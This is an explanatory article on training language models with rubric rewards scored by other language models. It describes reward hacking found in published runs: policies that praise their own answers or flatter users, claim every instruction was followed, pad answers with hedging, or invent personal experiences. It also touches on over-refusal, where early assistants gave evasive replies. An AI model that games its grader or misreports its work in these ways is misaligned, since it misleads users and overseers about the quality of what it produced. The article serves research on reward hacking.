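# Language models as graders in reinforcement learning: rubric rewards and how models learn to exploit them

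## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards is a way of fine-tuning a large language model. The model answers a prompt, a second language model scores the answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method mainly where no program can check an answer. A script can compare the final number in a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but there is no such test for an answer about chest pain. A doctor could write a rubric for it by listing what a good answer should contain.

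The model being trained is the policy, and the model that scores its answers is the grader. The grader's score, called the training score, is a proxy for the answer's true quality by the standard the rubric's writers had in mind. Training raises the training score in the hope that true quality, which nobody measures during training, will rise too.

### Learning from human comparisons

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF at OpenAI to train GPT-3 to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written, then went through three steps.

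The first step was to collect human comparisons. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

In the second step, they fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For each pair, fitting minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the number for the answer the person preferred, r₂ is the number for the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When one answer's number is 1 higher than another's, the model predicts that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

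The third step was reinforcement learning. The policy generated answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raised the probability of answers that scored well.

In this last step, the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from the kinds that people had ranked, which all came from earlier models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At each token (a word or piece of a word), they subtracted β · log(p/p₀) from the reward, where p is the probability that the current policy gives the token, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. Text that the starting model would almost never have written therefore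 receives a large penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later proved in *Correlated Proxies* that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true objective, and that a weaker penalty suffices when the reward tracks that objective closely. Their theory favors a different measure of distance from the commonly used KL divergence.

RLHF works for any task on which people can choose between two answers, but Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists three drawbacks. RLHF requires many comparisons, it gives the developer no control over individual criteria, and the reward model can learn to reward incidental features such as length and formatting.

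### What the rubric replaces

With a rubric, the developer can skip the first two steps, collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model, because the grader is an existing language model with a prompt. The third step stays almost the same. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes rubrics as a drop-in replacement for the reward in any algorithm of this family. Human judgment still enters through the wording and weights of the criteria.

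Newer rubrics are usually written for a single prompt, whereas Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI used one fixed set of written principles for every prompt. Rezaei and colleagues had people write the rubrics, which averaged 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for expert questions in the sciences and mathematics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers. In their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish "atomic" rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question, from rubrics that score each dimension of quality on a scale. The training experiments usually use atomic rubrics.

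Each criterion carries a weight, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = (sum of the weights of positive criteria met + sum of the absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

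which always lies between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues reach much the same result by phrasing pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that no weight is negative. They also point out that an ordinary checkable reward is a special case, a rubric with one criterion that a program can verify.

The formula combines the grader's verdicts on every criterion, a method Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader gets the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, say from 1 to 10, and nobody specifies how to combine the criteria. This saves the developer from tuning weights, but the weights the grader in effect applies stay hidden, whereas explicit aggregation leaves a record of which criteria earned the points.

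Criterion-by-criterion scoring also varies in how many grader calls it needs. The training runs in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) query the grader once per criterion for each answer, while Mahmoud and colleagues ask for all the verdicts on an answer in one call, each with a short explanation. For 16 answers to a prompt and 18 criteria, the first method takes 288 calls and the second takes 16.

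The methods above score answers one at a time, but a grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one, as the labelers did in RLHF. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* uses pairwise comparison for tasks without a checkable answer, on the grounds that such tasks benefit from relative judgments. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers (16 answers make 120 pairs). One way to need fewer comparisons is to compare every answer with the same randomly chosen one.

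### From scores to an update

Most of the rubric experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs an extra network, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

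advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token of the answer gets the same advantage, and the update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm clips the change so that a single update cannot move the policy far. It adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

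Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn on the hand. The rubric gives +5 for advising the user to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, +3 for explaining when to see a doctor, +2 for advising the user to cover the burn with a clean dressing, and −4 for recommending butter or ice. The absolute values of the weights sum to 14. The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Cool water (+5) | When to see a doctor (+3) | Clean dressing (+2) | Butter or ice (−4) | Score | Advantage |
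|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | missing | met | avoided | 11/14 | +1.41 |
| B | missing | met | missing | avoided | 7/14 | 0 |
| C | met | missing | met | recommended | 7/14 | 0 |
| D | missing | met | missing | recommended | 3/14 | −1.41 |

The mean is 7/14 and the standard deviation is about 2.83/14, so answer A is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean and answer D is 1.41 below it. *OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. The version that divides by one less than the group size would give ±1.22.

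The update makes everything in A more likely and everything in D less likely. B and C affect the update only through the KL penalty. Because training reinforces the whole answer, it also reinforces A's failure to say when to see a doctor. D's one useful passage, on when to see a doctor, becomes less likely along with its advice about butter. B and C get the same score, although C contains harmful advice and B is nearly empty. The separate effect of each criterion emerges only over many groups of answers, where good and bad features appear in different combinations.

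Rezaei and colleagues use a slightly different formula that subtracts the weights of negative criteria the answer triggers and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a score can fall below zero. The four answers would then score 7/10, 3/10, 3/10 and −1/10. The advantages are the same because, for any one prompt, the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both.

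For the same reason, a criterion that all four answers meet has no effect on training. Suppose the rubric had a fifth item, worth +6, for plain language, and every answer earned it. The scores would rise to 17/20, 13/20, 13/20 and 9/20, but the advantages would still be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all the answers in a group get the same total, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. *DAPO* (2025) describes this problem in mathematics training, where the number of prompts with all answers correct keeps growing, and proposes discarding such groups and sampling others.

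This happens often in rubric training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and tested it on 100 fixed prompts at five points in training. At each point, all the answers in 27% to 44% of the groups had the same score, and the share was highest at the end. Equal scores alone don't show whether the answers have become alike or the rubric can no longer distinguish them.

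When a rubric score is a sum of points, a criterion that all answers pass or all answers fail has no effect on the gaps between their scores. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which infers an answer's quality from its whole pattern of passes and failures. With this model, even such a criterion can change the gaps.

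### Reward hacking and decoupling

Reward hacking means raising the training score in ways that do not raise true quality. In Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition, the reward must first be a reasonable proxy, meaning that it correlates with the true objective across the behavior of a starting policy. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the policy worse on the true objective than it was at the start. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. Faster traffic does mean shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but a policy trained to maximize speed can raise it without shortening commutes.

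Their threshold is strict, since a policy that improves and then loses half its gain would not count. A second term, decoupling, is useful for following a training run. It is the point after which the training score keeps rising but true quality does not. The policy may still be better than the model it started from at that point, in which case a developer who stops training there keeps the gain. Decoupling is hard to notice, though, because the training score looks equally healthy before and after it.

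### Grader error and rubric omission

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues call these verifier failure and rubric-design limitations.

Grader error can cause training to reinforce the wrong answer. Suppose that answer B in the burn example says "Treat the burn promptly," and the grader accepts this as advice to use cool running water. B's score rises from 7/14 to 12/14, and the advantages become about +0.77 for A, +1.05 for B, −0.35 for C and −1.47 for D. Training now reinforces B most strongly, although it omits the most important instruction. C gave that instruction, but its advantage falls even though its score has not changed. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that if such awards recur across groups, the policy learns to make generic statements instead of giving the specific information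 that the rubric asks for.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small grading mistakes. If four answers deserve the same score and the grader wrongly credits one of them with a single criterion, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, whatever the criterion's weight. Random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of groups, but if the grader consistently accepts a certain kind of vague sentence, the policy can learn to write such sentences. *Checking the Checkers (2026)*, a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, concludes that rubric graders fail mostly by over-crediting, which means marking a criterion as met when a reference judge marks it as not met. A reference judge is a stronger model or panel that checks answers but gives no reward.

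Even a perfect grader cannot make up for criteria that a rubric omits. If answer A went on to claim that a burn cooled within the hour never scars, it would still score 11/14, because the rubric has no criterion for the accuracy of its other statements. Rezaei and colleagues give a milder case, in which the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide awards +9 for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility, yet both get full marks.

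They also express the true reward as the weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric plus the weighted sum of those left out. Training follows only the first sum, so the gap between the direction training pushes the policy and the direction the true reward would push it is at most proportional to the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. Because this is an upper limit, a rubric that omits little weight must steer training in nearly the right direction, while one that omits a lot may or may not steer it wrong. The derivation assumes that the grader judges the listed criteria correctly, so grader error is an additional source of deviation.

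The training score can rise in the same way whether the grader misapplies the rubric or the rubric asks for the wrong things, so telling these faults apart requires outside judgments. To check the grading, Mahmoud and colleagues keep the answers and the rubric fixed and replace the grader with a panel of stronger models, so any disagreement about a criterion comes from the grading. To check the rubric, they have strong judges compare answers from the trained policy and the original model, with and without the rubric. If the judges prefer the trained policy's answers with the rubric but the original model's without it, the rubric is at fault. The two faults are harder to separate when a criterion is loosely worded, because careful readers can disagree about whether an answer meets it, and a stronger grader can't resolve the ambiguity.

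## Training comparisons between rubrics and other rewards

A developer can replace a reward model with a rubric without changing the rest of the training code, but few studies have tested whether the resulting policy is as good when everything else is held equal. In the most direct test so far, rubrics worked better for following detailed instructions, and a reward model worked better for general conversation.

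### The case for a rubric

The simplest argument for rubrics is that they need no comparison data. Language models can even write the rubrics, as they did in most of the experiments below.

A developer can also read a rubric and edit it. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping assistant at Amazon on criteria specific to each prompt. Its average helpfulness score was 69.7, against 54.8 for a version trained only on rewards that a program could check. But it had higher rates of duplicate recommendations (13.2% against 2.8%) and invented product identifiers (29.5% against 11.3%). The researchers then added five criteria aimed at such faults and applied them to every prompt. Duplicates fell to 1.6% and invented identifiers to 7.7%, while helpfulness dropped by less than a point. With a reward model, the researchers might have had to collect new comparisons to make the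 same correction.

Criteria also make grading easier, because a narrow question is easier to answer than "How good is this?" Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example in which a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages and stray symbols. Without a checklist, a grader gave both answers 100 out of 100. When the same grader had to judge whether the text was in Spanish and accurately translated, it gave them 95.2 and 0. A trained reward model also told them apart. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, add that concrete items leave less room for the grader's biases and make scores more consistent between runs.

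Finally, a rubric can set a different standard for each prompt. On the shopping benchmark, prompt-specific criteria gave a score of 67.6 on the main helpfulness measure, compared with 58.7 for one set of criteria used for all prompts.

### Rubrics against a grader without one

Gunjal and colleagues tested a separate rubric for each prompt in medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. Each model worked from the question and a reference answer, and labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. For a question about a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, one Essential criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours.

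The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and the researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. The grader in the main runs was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They compared five ways of scoring an answer:

- a direct rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with the reference answer
- four generic criteria for every prompt (correct, complete, concise and helpful), with equal weights
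- a prompt-specific rubric with explicit aggregation, using weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall
- a prompt-specific rubric with implicit aggregation, giving a rating from 1 to 10

The simple baseline, the direct rating, is a language-model grader without a rubric, so the experiment measures what a rubric adds to such a grader. It can't show whether rubrics are better than RLHF, because none of the five rewards comes from a trained reward model.

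The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In the final version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method beat the direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms. (Scale's web page still shows 28%, which comes from the first version and a subset of 1,000 conversations.) On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was 7%. Implicit aggregation did best overall, and generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones.

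Some of the advantage over the direct rating came from the reference answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points. Once the reference answer was available, turning it into a rubric added 4.2 more points, which is a fairer measure of what the rubric itself contributes. Training with rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8%, about the same as training with model-written ones. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because apparently the same recipe scored 37.2% in another comparison in the study. In that comparison, removing the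 importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the Pitfall criteria made no difference, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

The study also found that rubrics help small graders most. One test used 3,027 pairs, each made up of a clinician-approved answer and a copy that a language model had deliberately made worse. Having the rubric helped graders of every size pick the better answer, and it helped the smaller ones most. The training results are less regular:

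| Grader during training | Direct rating | Rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The smallest grader gained the most from the rubric, but the next smallest gained almost nothing. This suggests that a rubric can substantially help a weak grader, but that the benefit doesn't steadily rise or fall with grader size.

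HealthBench also suits rubric training unusually well. It scores answers against lists of medical criteria, which the policy had learned to satisfy, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but avoids this problem because its questions have an answer key.

### Rubrics against trained reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues directly compared rubrics with other rewards. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI systems. For each one, they had smaller models write answers of varying quality, then asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the ways an answer could fail. The list became a checklist with a weight for each item.

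The same 72-billion-parameter model then graded answers, giving each item a score from 0 to 100. Single scores were noisy, so the researchers averaged 25 for each item. When a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain keyword, they averaged the program's result with the grader's score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than online reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. The model wrote two answers to each instruction before training began, and the checklist scores determined which was better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. For comparison, they also chose the better answers with two trained reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and with the 72-billion-parameter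 grader without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Skywork | ArmoRM | Grader, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (overall) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled win rate) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

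IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare the model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4's answers. Only checklist training improved on the starting model in all five. It beat the better of the two reward models by 2.6 points on IFEval, 0.6 on InFoBench and 4.9 on FollowBench. Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and led by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

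The checklist grader was much larger than either reward model, but size alone does not explain its lead, because the same grader did worse on every benchmark without a checklist. How the checklists were made also mattered a good deal. When a model extracted them from the instructions without seeing any answers, the trained policy scored 76.9 on IFEval (below the starting model) and 72.8 on FollowBench. Removing the checking programs lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8.

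The checklists generally trained better policies than the reward models, even though the reward models usually did better on RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer picks the preferred answer in a pair. Skywork, one of the reward models, scored 98.1 on reasoning and 93.0 on safety, while the checklists scored 88.5 and 71.4. Accuracy on a preference test, the usual basis for choosing a reward, is therefore a poor guide to how useful the reward will be in training.

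DPO on prepared pairs also puts little pressure on the grader. The policy never gets scores for new answers during training, so it has few chances to find out what the grader wrongly rewards. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison under online reinforcement learning, where that pressure is present. They started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a newer Skywork reward model as the alternative. Their results on two parts of Arena-Hard were:

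| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Reward model | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward model with length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, rewritten prompts | 76.5 | 58.9 |

In training with the reward model, answers grew longer until they exceeded the benchmark's length limits, and scores collapsed. A length penalty fixed most of the problem, but the researchers still describe this baseline as unstable in their setup.

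Training with rubrics on the original prompts gave better results than the penalized reward model on creative writing and worse results on hard prompts, and it left the policy slightly below its starting point on both. The gains appeared only after the researchers also rewrote each prompt as a concrete scenario with a definite core answer. They did this because an open question such as "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that a rubric must either be vague or require one arbitrary version.

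Rewriting a question could also make it less useful for training. One careless rewrite turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about what a particular 2018 guideline said. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so they gave GRPO no training signal. The more careful rewrite described an athlete's test result, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

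Training on the original prompts also showed signs of reward hacking. The training score rose while the score on held-out prompts fell. Answers grew 56% longer and contained more than twice as much hedging language.

A third comparison comes from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained both a rubric writer and a grader on preference pairs. Reward models learn from the same kind of data, so the two methods are less distinct here. The paper then used the rubric writer and grader to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The resulting model scored 57.8 on Arena-Hard and 42.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1 and 41.5 for Skywork. The Skywork figures come from earlier papers, so the one-point lead on AlpacaEval may reflect differences in setup. Still, the result suggests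 that the checklists' weakness in general conversation is not inherent to rubrics.

### Results that need no language-model judge

A language model measured most of these gains, which is a weakness when the method under test also trains a policy to score well with a language model. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that graders have favored answers from their own model family even on objective criteria, in some cases accepting up to half of the wrong answers.

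A few of the benchmarks avoid the problem because a program or an answer key decides the score. Results on these are modest, including the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond. Checklists added 1.3 points on IFEval, which uses a program to check instructions such as length limits, but Zhang and colleagues' full method lowered the score there by 1.7 points. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives with fixed answers, their method added 4.3 points in a single run, while rubrics on the original prompts added only 0.2.

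In these studies, humans mostly reviewed the checklists and the graders' verdicts. Separate studies with human raters are needed to tell whether people would prefer the trained policies' answers.

### How much the choice of grader matters

Stronger graders did not produce better policies when Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with three graders, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings fixed. The starting model scored 68.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. Training raised the score to 71.9 with Qwen3-32B as the grader, 71.2 with the much larger Qwen3-235B, and 70.4 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training with Qwen3-32B also led to the highest score on a Chinese legal benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for both tests, which might have favored the policy trained with it, but no such advantage appeared.

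The result is surprising because graders make quite different mistakes. People reviewed 100 verdicts on individual criteria:

| Grader | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 18 |

The reviewers could see the graders' verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them, but the differences are large. These differences did little harm, probably in part because GRPO cancels out any leniency that benefits all the answers in a group equally.

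It probably also helped that the researchers wrote criteria containing the facts needed for grading. A grader can check "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" by looking for that statement, while checking "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation" requires scientific knowledge. Graders agreed with a reference judge more often on criteria that included the facts than on those that didn't (0.72 against 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the 0.61 figure is based on only 59 criteria.

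I would not generalize this far.

The runs lasted only 60 steps, which gave the policies little time to find a grader's weak points. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) scored answers on yes-or-no statements, such as whether they contained judgmental language. They called the choice of grader "highly impactful." Mahmoud and colleagues found policies that exploited their graders even though the graders had rubrics.

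### What grading costs

Writing out a verdict on every criterion takes far more computation than producing a reward model's single number, and grading can take more computation than training. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors to grade their answers, but about 3 hours on a similar machine to train each policy. Averaging 5 scores instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

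Online training multiplies the number of grader calls. Zhang and colleagues' instruction-following run was short, at 60 steps, but with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, it produced about 61,000 answers. At one call per criterion and about five prompt-specific criteria per answer, grading them would take roughly 300,000 calls.

The cost of grading depends on the price of each call as well as the number of calls. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a total grading bill of about $12 for 50 training steps on some 320 prompts, with a small commercial model as the grader. The average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. A specialized grader can also save time. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter grader took 33.5 seconds to process 100 samples, while comparable graders that reason at length before deciding took about 170 to 260 seconds.

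Cost can also affect what a rubric contains. Zhang and colleagues had 18 general criteria for their shopping assistant, and the full set gave the lowest error rates. They used only five in the main experiments because each extra criterion required another call to the grader for every answer. Cutting criteria to save money makes a rubric more likely to omit something important.

### Where the human judgment goes

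Rubrics can replace the reward model, but they still depend on human judgment, much of which the grader has already learned in its own training. Viswanathan and colleagues note that developers almost universally train today's models with human feedback after teaching them to follow instructions. A developer who uses such a model as a grader is therefore reusing comparisons that somebody else collected.

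Rubrics bring in further judgment, because even when a language model writes the criteria, people usually decide what it should aim for and correct its mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed in early runs that policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, and gave it the maximum weight. Reference answers are another source of judgment. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics from o3-mini led to a score of 35.9% when it had seen reference answers and 32.4% when it had not. Among rubrics written without reference answers, those from GPT-4o led to the highest score, 34.2%.

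Some developers also train the grader, which requires some of the data collection that rubrics were meant to avoid. Xu and colleagues found that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model that wrote and applied its own rubrics averaged 58.9 on tests of picking the better answer, while their trained system averaged 74.8. The AdvancedIF project also fine-tuned its grader on human-annotated data, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. The older OpenAI system used comparison data to set the weights of its yes-or-no statements.

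For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a grader that is also improved through reinforcement learning. The policy network acts as the grader. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. But a policy that grades its own answers may have the same blind spots when grading as when answering, and a high training score would not reveal them.

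## Reports from developers who trained on graders' scores

Since 2022, developers who train on a language model's judgments have described what went wrong in their own runs. In most of these runs, the developers were not trying to produce reward hacking, so their reports show that it arises in ordinary development. But the reports rarely include a comparison run, and they cover only what the developers noticed and chose to publish.

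### Written principles in place of human labels

In Anthropic's first attempts to train a harmless assistant, crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often gave answers like "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would explain its objections, and they wanted to be able to change the standard without collecting new labels.

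The researchers wrote 16 principles about harm. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." A model first criticized and revised its own answers using the principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the revisions. The new model then wrote pairs of answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Another language model picked the better answer in each pair according to a randomly chosen principle.

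The language model made 182,831 comparisons about harm without human labels. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the whole set and trained the policy as in RLHF. The language model's judgments therefore affected the policy indirectly, through the reward model.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than models trained on human labels. Part of its lead may come from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. They were now supposed to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless, but the models trained on human labels had learned from earlier labels that favored evasion.

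With too much training, the policy became harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies. Asked "Are white people superior to other races?", it explained that the idea is false and harmful, then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The principles may have encouraged the comforting phrases, since a kind closing line makes almost any answer sound more polite and friendly.

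The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusing the user or overreacting to them. They also found that using all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using only one.

Another fix was to make the labels less confident. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was nearly certain of its choice, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. In the formula for fitting a reward model, a 99% preference puts the rewards for two answers about 4.6 points apart, while a 60% preference puts them 0.4 apart. The limit therefore greatly reduces the extra reward a policy can get by exaggerating whatever the judge liked. Bai and colleagues assessed these fixes mostly by reading answers, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

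### Answers that praised themselves

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University used rubrics directly as rewards, mainly for creative writing and emotionally sensitive conversation. They built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In early runs, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to raise its score without improving its answers, by complimenting users on their questions and praising its own responses.

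The researchers found these habits by examining answers with unusually high scores. They then added a check to the later stages of training. An answer gets no reward, however good the rest of it is, if its first sentence praises the question or if any part of the text praises the answer itself. "This is a great question" fails the check, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" passes because it praises the subject rather than the question.

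Looking at unusually high scores is a good way to find tricks that raise a score a lot, but it could miss a habit that adds a little to the score of every answer. The check is also narrow, since a compliment in the second sentence would pass. Huang and colleagues say that it prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs and let them train for longer. They do not report a run of the later stages without the check, and those stages also used different tasks, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the check.

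One of their sample answers suggests a problem that the check would not catch. A rubric for "plain narrative" rewarded simple sentences, restrained emotion and a sense of authenticity. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no such experiences. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, in prose that was not very plain ("My body was a symphony of ache"). The researchers present this style as more human, but the trek never happened, and the rubric had no criterion for truthfulness.

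*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same self-praise on a different kind of task at Meta, which was training its Llama 4 Maverick model to follow long, detailed instructions. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy added lines such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The grader's prompt asked for an overall yes or no as well as a verdict on each criterion, so these lines stated the conclusion that would earn the reward.

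The team added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of odd material such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They compare answers to a teacher's request for number jokes. Without the extra criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, vouched for the whole set, then revised a joke and repeated everything until the text broke off. With the criteria, its answer contained five jokes and nothing else.

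He and colleagues also trained the grader. Human experts judged answers criterion by criterion and explained their verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of Maverick on these judgments for about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding it for matching the experts' verdicts. They measured its agreement with people on separate examples using the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and equals 1 at perfect agreement.

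| Grader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Maverick before training | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning on human judgments | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

The trained grader still made many mistakes, and one of the sample answers looks tidy but breaks the user's instruction. The user wanted an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original grader wrote an invitation, then rewrote it repeatedly while trying to count the exclamation points. The policy trained with the improved grader wrote a single invitation, which the researchers present as the better result even though it has ten exclamation points.

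The full method raised Maverick's score on the team's own benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%. The judge was o3-mini, which had not supplied the training reward, so the policy could not directly learn to exploit its weaknesses. But o3-mini agreed with people only about as well as the trained grader did, and the two may make some of the same mistakes. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, although it had little room to improve.

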